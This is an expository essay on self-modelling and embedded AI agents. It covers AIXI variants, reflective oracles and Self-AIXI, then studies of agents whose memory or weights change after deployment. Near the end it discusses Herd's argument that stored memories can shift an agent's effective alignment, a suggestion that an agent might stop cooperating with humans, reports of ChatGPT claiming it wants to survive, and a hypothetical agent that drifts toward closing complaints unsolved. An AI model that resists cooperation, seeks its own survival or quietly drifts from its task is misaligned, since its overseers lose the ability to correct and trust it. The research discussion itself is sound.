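Their test uses about the simplest environment possible. It returns the agent's last action as its reward, so choosing 1 earns 1 and choosing 0 earns 0. A 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability the joint predictor gives to the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, however long the pattern has held. Ordinary AIXI cannot fail in this way, because "return the last action" is one of its candidate environments and no sequence of actions is evidence against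 it.

A small change to the predictor, called normalization, removes this failure. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, so normalization divides each by their sum. If the predictor gives 0.60 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalization raises the 0.60 to 0.60/0.61, or about 98 percent. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that a program can simulate, even if an adversary picks the actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

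Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong in the copying environment. The normalized probability of the correct bit approaches 1, so the original predictor must assign almost no probability to the wrong bit. The missing probability is the amount by which its probabilities for the two bits fall short of 1, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. On that interpretation, the predictor learns the copying rule but keeps assigning probability to the game ending.

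Wyeth and Hutter also stress that a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce one of the adversarial sequences behind the negative result. Those sequences must be uncomputable, but that doesn't rule them out, because joint AIXI's choices are uncomputable too. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments, and the common belief that it must fail is still unproved.

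### The grain-of-truth condition

A more thorough remedy is to enlarge the hypotheses until they include the agent. A Bayesian learner has a grain of truth if it starts by giving some positive weight $w$ to the true world, itself included. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, even if the world keeps changing. Its total expected prediction error, added up over its whole life and measured in bits, is at most

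$$\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

If the true world starts with a weight of 1/1,024, for example, the total is at most 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

The condition is hard to meet because it is circular. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two players, each with a list of policies the other might follow. The first player works out the best response to its list. If that response is missing from the second player's list, the second player can add it. But this changes what the second player expects and therefore its own best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. This process may never end. The players need lists that already contain the best responses to those lists.

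A single agent predicting itself has the same problem. Its initial beliefs affect how it acts, and its actions are part of the truth it has to learn, whereas in ordinary learning the truth doesn't depend on the learner's initial beliefs.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Normally an oracle can't answer questions about machines that use it, so theorists need a second, stronger oracle for those, then a third for machines that use the second, and so on. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that a single oracle can answer questions about machines that use it if it sometimes answers at random.

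Every question to the oracle has the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

This avoids paradox even for a machine designed to contradict the oracle. The machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $y$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. If $1-y$ were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $y$ equal to 1 and $1-y$ equal to 0, a contradiction. If $1-y$ were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making $1-y$ equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is $y=\tfrac12$,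 so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability.

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose candidate environments can consult such an oracle. A machine with the same oracle can run reflective AIXI, so the candidate environments include ones that contain other reflective AIXI agents. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is "limit computable". This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's behavior, although nobody can tell when it has settled.

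Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Because its oracle is limit-computable, it has an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer. No one has shown this for AIXI itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by constructing a class of limit-computable strategies that has a grain of truth for every computable game. Even if the players don't know the rules at the start, some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

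Some machines run forever without producing an output, and the oracle can arbitrarily treat their missing probability as a 0 or a 1. Meulemans and colleagues think this departs from the spirit of Solomonoff induction, but show that it does not seriously harm predictions about computable environments.

### Self-AIXI and the need to explore

Reflective AIXI still plans as AIXI does, by assuming that it will make the best possible choice at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces that assumption with a prediction. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about the policy it is itself following. It then chooses

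$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q(h,a)$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the total reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterward behaves as its self-model predicts. The self-model can learn that the agent tends to pick better actions as it gains experience, so the agent takes its own future progress into account. In principle, the self-model could also include a rule such as "after a blow to the head, act at random", which has no place in AIXI's planning.

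Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but only under two assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses about itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues showed that reflective oracles make this possible, and Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result. The other assumption is a technical condition on the agent's predictions about courses of action it does not take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that every reasonable set of hypotheses satisfies it, with a few exotic exceptions.

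Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For a certain version of the simplicity weighting, they constructed a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally by its own standards, even though it has a grain of truth. The construction uses dogmatic beliefs: the agent expects disaster from any change in its behavior, so it never changes its behavior and never finds out that it was wrong.

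Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, replaced the technical condition with exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI acts at random in a small fixed share of steps. Given a grain of truth, they proved that with probability 1

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\bigl[V^*(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $V^*$ is the highest expected reward any policy could earn from the agent's current situation, $V^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of the agent's own policy, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that can be made arbitrarily small by having the agent explore less.

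An agent can permanently disable itself and still satisfy this guarantee, which compares it only with the best policy from its present situation. Once the agent is disabled, every policy does equally badly. Meulemans and colleagues make this point about exploring agents in general. Suppose an agent picks one of ten commands at random in 5 percent of steps, and one of the ten would stop it for good. On average, it will choose that command at random after about 200 steps, and its behavior will still count as optimal under the theorem afterward.

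Kim and Lee also designed an agent called AIQI, which learns to predict its own future reward directly and has no model of its environment. With a grain of truth and some exploration, it satisfies the same guarantee. However, if another policy produced the history it learns from, AIQI may learn which actions work well for an agent that keeps behaving like that policy, a weakness AIXI lacks. A persistent agent could face this problem after an upgrade, when a new model learns from years of an old model's logs.

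### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI models itself, but it keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from those about the environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone much further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, so any part of it can change as the computation proceeds. Wyeth and Hutter write that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

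Meulemans and colleagues define an agent whose hypotheses are "universes", rules that assign probabilities to the entire sequence of actions and percepts. The agent combines these into a weighted mixture, $\rho$, which supplies a self-model, $\rho(a_t\mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$. The agent's own actions can change what it expects from the environment, as in joint AIXI, but this agent can also be proved to have a grain of truth, which joint AIXI cannot.

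Meulemans and colleagues show two ways to achieve this. One adapts reflective oracles. The other uses a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which averages over all machines of a certain kind. These machines can query the predictor, for example to check whether it assigns more than 70 percent probability to the next bit being a 1. The definition is circular because the predictor and the machines depend on each other, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists.

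The new device ignores machines that never produce an output, so it is closer to Solomonoff's original method than a reflective oracle is. But all the agents that use it must share the same initial weighting of hypotheses, whereas agents with reflective oracles can start from different ones. Each machine must also fix a limit on its queries before making any. The agents therefore cannot plan over an infinite future, although they can plan further ahead as time passes.

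With either device, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including predictions of its own actions. This is the best formal support for the view that agents can learn about themselves from data. An agent doesn't need a special theory of the self as long as the right hypothesis is among those it considers.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Treating one's own actions as evidence matters most when the world contains similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. But two copies of the same agent will make the same choice, so both do better if they cooperate.

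Their agents aren't told that they are copies. They have to work it out over repeated rounds, and they care only about the reward in the current round. Let $p$ be the probability an agent gives to facing a copy of itself, and let $c$ be the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. The expected rewards are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2\,[\,p+(1-p)c\,]\qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1+2(1-p)c$$

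The difference is $2p-1$, so the agent should cooperate exactly when it is more than 50 percent confident that the other player is a copy.

Suppose both agents start at 10 percent, so both defect. Their matching moves are evidence that they are copies. Say that a randomly drawn policy has a 1 in 8 chance of defecting in all of the first three rounds, and a 1 in 16 chance of defecting in all of the first four. If the players are copies, only one policy has to have behaved this way, but if they are unrelated, two policies must have done so independently. After three rounds the probability of facing a copy is about 47 percent, and after four it is

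$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times\frac{1}{16}}=0.64$$

The agents therefore defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on.

This result depends on the agents' initial beliefs. If 20 percent of randomly drawn policies defect forever, a run of defections is less surprising, and the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy cannot rise above about 36 percent. The agents then defect forever, even though they are identical. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favors cooperation, because describing two copies takes about half as much information as describing two different agents of similar complexity.

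Cooperation also depends on a disputed decision rule. The agents studied by Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and it recommends defecting because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate the kind of conditional probabilities it uses. Their theorem about accurate predictions doesn't show that the rule is correct.

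The same way of reasoning can also trap an agent in its usual behavior, because an agent that treats its actions as evidence may regard any departure from that behavior as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some initial beliefs would make an agent stick to that policy, so the agent might behave badly even if it predicts its own behavior perfectly.

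### The connection to current AI models

Meulemans and colleagues point out that foundation models, the large pretrained models behind most AI agents, already resemble their mixture $\rho$. An agent's transcript contains its commands and their results, so a model trained to predict the next token of such transcripts learns to predict both. It also avoids the regress of agents predicting one another's predictions, because it answers without simulating any agent. Its predictions may be inaccurate. Written reasoning can then improve them by adding computation, but it adds no new information about the world.

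They see practical uses for this, because many deployed agents will run on the same few models and might coordinate with little communication if they recognized their similarity. But they note that developers usually treat the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that worked in the past. They think agents in a changing world should use the predictor to anticipate the future, including changes in their own behavior.

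Foundation models learn differently from the ideal agent, which updates exact probabilities over every possible universe using one unbroken record of its life. They gradually adjust their weights on separate batches of text, then adapt to whatever is in their current context. Meulemans and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether this kind of training can approximate the ideal well enough to anticipate a changing world. Their theorems therefore do not guarantee that a deployed model will learn about itself.

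### What the proofs leave out

All of these agents have unlimited computing power, which is how they avoid Soares's objection that a bounded predictor excludes every world that contains it. Reflective oracles make the agent and its hypotheses equally uncomputable, so a hypothesis can contain the agent. A real agent can't do this. It might still have a useful approximate model of itself, as people do, but the convergence theorems don't establish how good the approximation must be. Limit computability doesn't help much in practice either, since it guarantees that an answer will eventually be right but sets no limit on how long that takes.

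The proofs also don't account for how much computation an agent needs. They describe an agent only by its policy, so two agents with the same policy count as the same agent, even if one needs a thousand times as much computation. The proofs therefore don't cover Soares's Heating Up game, where the heat produced by the agent's computation decides the outcome.

In these models, the world also can't alter the agent's memory or program. Some allow the agent to die, but while it exists, it has its complete and correct history and runs exactly the program in its definition. The bookkeeping agent that mistakes its old guess for a fact has no guarantee that its records are complete or correct, and an agent that edits its own configuration can lose the guarantee that it runs the program in its definition. Kim and Lee acknowledge a similar gap for continual learning. The theory assumes a perfect Bayesian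 learner, so it leaves out catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge as it learns new things.

Self-improvement is the hardest of these omissions to repair. Self-AIXI can predict that it will choose better actions as it gains experience, but its program stays the same. Wyeth and Hutter write that reflective AIXI's one serious limitation is its unlimited computing power, because this leaves unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself. An agent that can already complete any calculation has no use for a faster processor or more efficient code, so it has no reason to risk rewriting itself.

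## Evidence from agents that manage their own memory

The ideal agents in these proofs have a complete and correct record of their past. An agent built on a language model with frozen weights has only the text that its runtime puts in the prompt. Anything it has learned since its release must therefore be in that text or in the code around the model.

The agent writes much of the text itself. It keeps notes about facts it has found, and it may write the summaries that replace older parts of a long session. It saves skills, which are instructions or code for tasks it has done before, and it sometimes edits the instruction file at the start of every prompt. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, describe the arrangement with two formulas:

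$$y_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t,c_t),\qquad c_{t+1}=f(c_t,\mathcal{H}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current task, $c_t$ is the stored text and code, and $y_t$ is what the agent does. The rule $f$ revises the stored material using the agent's history $\mathcal{H}_t$. The weights $\theta$ have no time subscript because they stay the same. What the agent writes into $c$ affects what it does later, including what it later writes into $c$.

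An agent may also depend on traces that nobody set aside as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which the environment served as external memory for reinforcement-learning agents, although the agents did not deliberately create that memory. Similarly, a coding agent that leaves comments in a program will read them when it returns, and an operator who restores the agent's notes folder does not restore those comments.

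### One error's path through the memory cycle

Suppose a persistent agent runs a company's nightly data export. One night the export fails because of a brief network fault. The agent restarts the database and tries again. This time the export works, as it would have without the restart.

1. The agent writes a note: "Export failed. Restarted the database. Second attempt worked." Every sentence is true.
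2. A month later the runtime has a model compress the notes, and this one becomes "Restarting the database fixes failed exports." A sequence of events has turned into a cause.
3. The export fails again, this time because a disk is full. The runtime searches for notes that resemble the problem and puts the restart rule in the prompt.
4. The agent restarts the database, which disconnects everyone using it. Meanwhile a scheduled cleanup happens to free some disk space, so the export works, and the agent adds a second success to its note.

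The model reads the rule as text, just as it reads an error message or a list of files, and it has no other memory of the first night to check the rule against. It can therefore mistake the rule for an observation, as the bookkeeping agent could mistake its guess about euros for one.

The agent's later experience may not correct the mistake. Suppose 80 percent of failed exports succeed on the second attempt whatever the agent does. If the agent always restarts the database first, its records after 20 failures will show about 16 successes following a restart and no attempts without one. These records contain no evidence about whether restarting helps, even though they seem to support the rule strongly. The agent would have to skip the restart a few times to find out, much as Self-AIXI has to explore.

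*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of error memory pollution. Its examples are a hallucinated observation that an agent later reuses as fact, an accidental success that becomes a general strategy, and a temporary condition that the agent assumes still holds. The paper says existing systems often save a claim without its source, its date, the agent's confidence in it, or the episodes that supported it. Compression can also lose details that the agent needs to act. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary may omit an exact identifier or date and still score well on general tests of recall.

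Some notes are correct when the agent writes them and become wrong later. In an example from *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), an agent looks up a friend's payment address, sends money and saves the address. The address then changes. The next time, the agent finds its note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. The paper argues that an agent can tell whether a memory is still valid only by checking the live environment when it uses the memory. Checking takes time and money, so the agent has to decide when it is worthwhile. If there is a 1 percent chance that the address is out of date and a wrong payment would cost 200 dollars, relying on the note costs 2 dollars on average, far more than opening the contacts app.

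### A memory that the environment can alter

Nobody tampered with the notes in these examples, but *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose environment can change their memory at any time. The agents have unlimited computing power and their programs are safe from interference, but at each step they have only the history the environment gives them.

Such an agent has one good check. It can run its own policy $\pi$ on the observations it remembers and see whether it would have taken the actions it remembers. If

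$$\dot a_{1:k}\neq\pi(\dot o_{<k})$$

the memory is false. (The dots mark remembered actions and observations, which may differ from the real ones.) Wyeth's revised version of AIXI relies on the same kind of recalculation.

Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can evade the check indefinitely. The environment lets the agent live through ten steps, erases the last five from its memory, changes the final observation that remains, and repeats this. The agent would have chosen every action it remembers, so it finds nothing wrong, even though it has lost its memory of half the steps it lived through.

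With a reliable clock, the agent could detect this trick by counting the missing steps. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that a clock is not enough for some agents. In certain environments, a reward-maximizing agent such as AIXI eventually becomes predictable, and the environment can then construct a complete false history of the right length, containing exactly the actions the agent would have taken. An agent that seeks knowledge above all is harder to deceive because its choices cannot stay predictable, so the environment can make only a limited number of changes before the agent could detect one.

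Unreliable memory can also make random behavior better than any deterministic policy. In another of their proofs, the environment always gives the agent the same memory. The environment records the agent's first action and afterward rewards only other actions. A deterministic agent repeats its first action because its memory never changes, so it never earns any reward. If there are two possible actions, an agent that flips a coin each time earns half the maximum reward on average.

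Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so they could escape this last trap. But the randomness makes the consistency check much weaker, because an agent that repeats an old decision and gets a different answer can't conclude that its memory was changed. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could verify its past. They also found no fully satisfactory way to design an agent that takes possible tampering into account. To choose an action, such an agent must predict what it will do in its next memory state, but in that state it will have to guess what it did before, so its reasoning about the past and the future becomes circular.

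*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests a more realistic case, in which an agent has a small secure memory and a larger one that the environment can change. If the secure memory holds a short digital fingerprint of the agent's notes, any later change to the notes will produce a mismatch. This would reveal tampering of the kind Orseau and Ring describe, without requiring the agent to reconstruct its past decisions. It would not reveal the faulty restart rule, because the agent's runtime wrote that rule and nobody has altered it since. For current agents, accidental errors may therefore be harder to deal with than tampering.

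### An agent that misread its own summary

When the prompt of a long session becomes too full, the runtime often replaces most of it with a summary, a step called compaction. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a test in which a single message triggered compaction, and the logs recorded it. When Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it explained the term correctly but said no. It acknowledged the summary in its prompt but claimed that the system had provided it at the start of the conversation as a sort of briefing.

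The agent saw evidence of its own compaction but invented another origin for it. Waites explains that to recognize the summary as a replacement, the agent would have to remember the time before the summary existed, and compaction had erased that memory. When the runtime added a line with the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly.

The added line does not bring back what the summary left out. If a detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. Waites imagines a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sports for four hours. The summaries keep the sports but lose the gambling problem, and the chatbot later gives the user betting tips. A runtime can prevent this by pinning important passages, or copying them unchanged through every compaction. However, the user or the agent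 has to recognize in advance that they are important.

### Rewriting instructions as the work changes

Agents might learn to keep better notes if they find out which of their attempts succeed. Chen and colleagues tested this with one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. They took tasks from three benchmarks: BIRD, in which the agent answers questions by querying a database, BFCL, in which it serves users by calling software functions, and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. The tasks came in blocks of 50, and the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Nobody told it when a block ended or that it should preserve its older skills. There were four sequences:

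- In topic drift, the agent worked on three BIRD databases in turn.
- In workflow drift, the functions stayed the same but the correct behavior reversed. Users in the first BFCL block left out necessary details, so the agent had to ask for them. Users in the second block supplied everything, and the scoring penalized unnecessary questions.
- In domain drift, the agent went from ScienceWorld to BFCL to BIRD.
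- Compound drift combined these changes, with two BIRD databases followed by the two BFCL blocks.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of revising the stored material. The results are averages over the four sequences, in percentage points of accuracy, from a starting average of 62 percent:

| Method | What it changes | Gain right after practice | Loss from work on other tasks | Net gain at the end |
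|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Adds a note after each task and later retrieves the most similar one | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | Rewrites a strategy section that appears in every prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Edits the prompt, memory files, skill files and runtime code | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The losses include both harm to tasks the agent had not yet practiced and forgetting of tasks it had, so the columns do not add up. The agent finished with higher average accuracy than it started with in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and sequence. But GEPA, which learned the most from each block, also lost the most when the work changed.

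The clearest reversal came under workflow drift. Before practice, the agent asked for missing details in fewer than 6 percent of the attempts that called for it. By the end of the first block, GEPA had raised that share to 30 percent and improved accuracy on those tasks by 15.5 points. In the second block, GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions to favor immediate action. The share then fell to 11 percent, and accuracy lost 13 of the 15.5 points it had gained. Keeping several copies of a rule did not protect it. Under compound drift, Meta-Harness wrote a rule against guessing into its prompt, memory and skill files, and a later edit overwrote all three copies.

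Compression also caused losses. When the tasks in compound drift changed from databases to software functions, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one (1,034 characters). By the end, a 4-point gain on one database had disappeared. The database advice to explore before acting had already lowered accuracy on the first kind of BFCL task by 6.8 points, before the agent had seen any tasks of that kind.

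ReasoningBank avoided much of this by leaving the shared prompt alone, but it often retrieved the wrong notes. By the end of workflow drift, it retrieved a note from the block where questions were wrong in 52 percent of the attempts that called for a question. In 46 percent of the attempts that did not call for one, it retrieved a note from the block where questions were right. The requests were worded so similarly that no similarity threshold could have separated them, though a search that also checked whether the user had supplied all the details might have. The experiment used only one model, and a stronger one might organize its instructions better.

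### Claims that memory is enough

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* makes the broader claim that agents can keep learning through memory without continual changes to their weights. It describes two loops, one that updates what the agent stores and another that uses the agent's results to improve the rules for storing it. A memory helps only if the agent keeps it, finds it and performs better by using it. The paper is a framework, and its curves relating performance to memory size are synthetic illustrations. It also says that moving memory outside the model changes the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones but doesn't resolve it. Chen and colleagues' findings support this, because the overwriting that researchers have long studied in weights also happened in prompts.

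*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) reports much larger gains for a persistent agent of the same name, whose supervisory layer sets goals, stores successful lines of reasoning and maintains a written self-model. In a 36-hour run in a simulated web environment, the agent's first-attempt success rate on hard tasks rose from 20 to 60 percent. It needed about 80 percent fewer reasoning steps on recurring problems because it reused stored solutions. In one six-hour period without user requests, it gave itself 13 tasks, including refining its self-model and reorganizing its memory.

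Sun and colleagues describe the study as small and exploratory, and say they did not systematically test which parts of the design mattered. It also lacks the comparison that *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* recommends, between an agent that keeps its memory and an identical one that resets. Replaying a stored plan saves reasoning steps, but the agent skips the thinking that might have revealed that the plan no longer fits, as the payment agent did when it paid a stranger.

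Sophia's self-model includes a list of things the agent can do. After one exercise, Sophia recorded that it had become proficient with a tool for reading scanned documents. A mistaken entry would be an error in the self-model, and Sophia would consult it when choosing later goals. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the entries were right.

### Restoring one file but not the rest

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that correcting an agent's visible instructions may leave its behavior largely unchanged. The paper divides an agent into five layers and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how fast it changes ($\mu$), how easily people can observe a change ($o$), how fully they can reverse it ($r$) and how strongly it affects later behavior ($c$). The difficulty of governing a layer is then

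$$g=\frac{\mu\,c\,(1-r)}{o+0.05}$$

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on behavior | Reversibility | Observability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training that shapes conduct | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description in a file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes after release | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

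Tallam chose these scores to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. A self-description changes often, but people can read it and restore an old version. People can also read a memory, but they may not know how much it will influence the agent's decisions.

The framework grew out of work on Aineko, a live agent that runs continuously, has access to the internet and can edit its own character files. The paper's evidence comes from a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent began with a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favored quick, decisive answers and let the agent build up memories under it, then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated the agent's answers to five workplace decisions for decisiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. The original agent scored 2.0, the edited agent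 with memories 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

The remaining change may not have been a fault. The memories came from conversations in which users said that their team hated long analysis and cared more about speed than completeness, so an agent that kept its answers short may have been doing what its users asked. The experiment also had no control agent that stored the same requests but kept the careful description throughout, so it cannot show whether the temporary edit mattered.

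A follow-up used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 50 general technical questions and answers as the memory. On average, the restored agents' answers differed in meaning from the originals almost 80 percent as much as the edited agents' answers did. But agents with the edited description and no memory also gave answers that differed greatly from the originals. Tallam acknowledges that the result might reflect sensitivity to any change in the prompt, and plans a larger study to separate the two explanations.

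If the model's weights are frozen, an operator can undo such a change completely by restoring the description and clearing the memory, provided that the agent has left no traces elsewhere, such as comments in a program. Given the same task, the model then receives exactly the input it had at the beginning. However, the agent also loses everything useful it has learned.

### Beliefs that change how values apply

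Memory could change how an agent behaves even if the agent never edits its instructions. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd considers an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people. While working, it might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and save that conclusion to memory. Its values would be the same, but it would apply them very differently. Herd calls this a change in the agent's functional or effective alignment.

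Herd expects developers to add memory anyway, because an agent that can never learn anything new is of limited use. Developers would like to prevent the agent from learning beliefs that shift its alignment, but these are hard to separate from useful lessons, such as where to file a report. The 2025 post offers little evidence. It mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, perhaps helped by its memory feature. Herd had not examined these closely, and proposed experiments in text-based simulations.

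Commenters replying to Herd mostly accepted the premise. One of them, plex, called it a main reason most current alignment work will fail with future systems. Herd disagreed, saying that aligning the underlying model would still matter but that the existing work leaves a gap. StanislavKrym suggested that an agent might come to believe that its own widespread use harms humanity and stop cooperating. Herd thought this was one of many possible outcomes and that nobody could yet predict which was likely.

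At first it was unclear whether OpenAI was adjusting ChatGPT's model for each user to give it memory. Users later noticed that ChatGPT either recalled a fact from an earlier session or did not, with no partial recall, and another commenter, gwern, concluded that it was retrieving stored text and a written summary of the user.

Testers who only sample an agent's sessions could miss the change Herd describes. A belief stored in a retrievable note affects only the sessions in which the runtime retrieves that note. If that happens in 5 percent of sessions, a tester who samples 20 sessions has a 36 percent chance of seeing none that the belief affected. A tester who can read the notes might find the belief at once if its importance is obvious.

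### Which failures involve the self-model

Most of these failures look like ordinary faults because the agent would have made the same mistakes with things that weren't its own. The payment agent would have paid the same stranger if a colleague had written the note. ReasoningBank's search would have confused the two kinds of BFCL task no matter who had stored the examples. Better tools could deal with both problems by checking an address before using it and by searching for more than similar wording.

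The part of Meta-Harness that proposed the edits was a separate coding agent running the same model. So although the overwritten instructions look more like an agent's failure to consider what its future self will need, the agent that made the mistake was in effect maintaining another agent's files. It also had not been told that older kinds of task still mattered.

The agent that denied its compaction understood compaction in general but had a wrong model of itself, and one sentence from the runtime corrected it. This is only one conversation, but it fits the skeptics' view that agents mainly lack information.

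The restart rule is harder to classify because the agent is wrong about itself as well as about databases. It mistakes its own untested conclusion for something it observed. Telling the agent that it never tested the rule might correct it, but after compression nobody may be able to tell it so. A runtime can count compactions because it performs them, and it can record when each note was written and by which model. But it cannot determine whether a claim began as a guess unless the agent marked it as one at the time or the original log survives.

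None of these experiments tested whether agents trust their own past conclusions more than a colleague's. Testers could do this by giving two identical agents the same false note, labeled as the agent's own work for one and as a colleague's for the other, and then showing both the same contrary evidence. If agents believed the note for longer when it was labeled as their own, the difference would be an error specific to how agents treat their own work.

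## Evidence from agents whose weights change after deployment

Training after release puts some of an agent's lessons into its weights, where it can't read them as it can read its notes. The weights then change over time, so they need a time subscript:

$$y_t\sim\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x_t,c_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=g(\theta_t,\mathcal{H}_t)$$

Here $g$ is the training procedure. The agent's history $\mathcal{H}_t$ includes what it did today, so today's actions help determine how it will behave tomorrow. To plan for that, the agent would have to predict the effects of its own training.

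Small changes can add up without leaving a record that the agent could check. Suppose a customer-service agent closes 1 percent of difficult complaints without solving them, and training slightly favors this because few customers object. If each update multiplies the odds of the behavior by 1.1, the odds after $n$ updates are

$$\frac{1.1^n}{99}$$

After 49 updates, the agent closes more than half of these complaints unsolved. Those updates take about ten days at one every five hours, the pace Cursor has reached with Composer. The agent never recommends closing complaints early in its notes. An engineer who compared each version only with the one before would never see the share closed unsolved rise by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

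### How far deployed systems go

Composer is the best-documented example of a deployed agent that learns this way. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

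Composer influences its future weights but does not manage its own training, because Cursor's engineers control the scoring and the releases. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organizations. They also expect agents to work on longer tasks, so users will give feedback less often but on finished results.

Quick updates also have the technical benefit of keeping training "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older model's data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy methods also cause less forgetting. The tight loop that Kulveit and colleagues warned about is therefore more stable in some ways than a loose one. But because users' reactions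 are noisy, even on-policy training needs large batches of data, and a single agent may not gather enough to learn this way alone.

Developers increasingly give agents new abilities without changing their weights. Hou and colleagues describe a shift in research from updating weights toward updating memory, skills and the rules for how agents interact.

Some research systems give the model a larger part in its own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and choose settings for the update. *SIA-W* (2026) describes an agent that first improves its tools, prompts and code, then trains its weights on feedback from the task. On a test of classifying legal charges, the agent scored 16 percentage points higher when it did both than when it changed only its tools, prompts and code.

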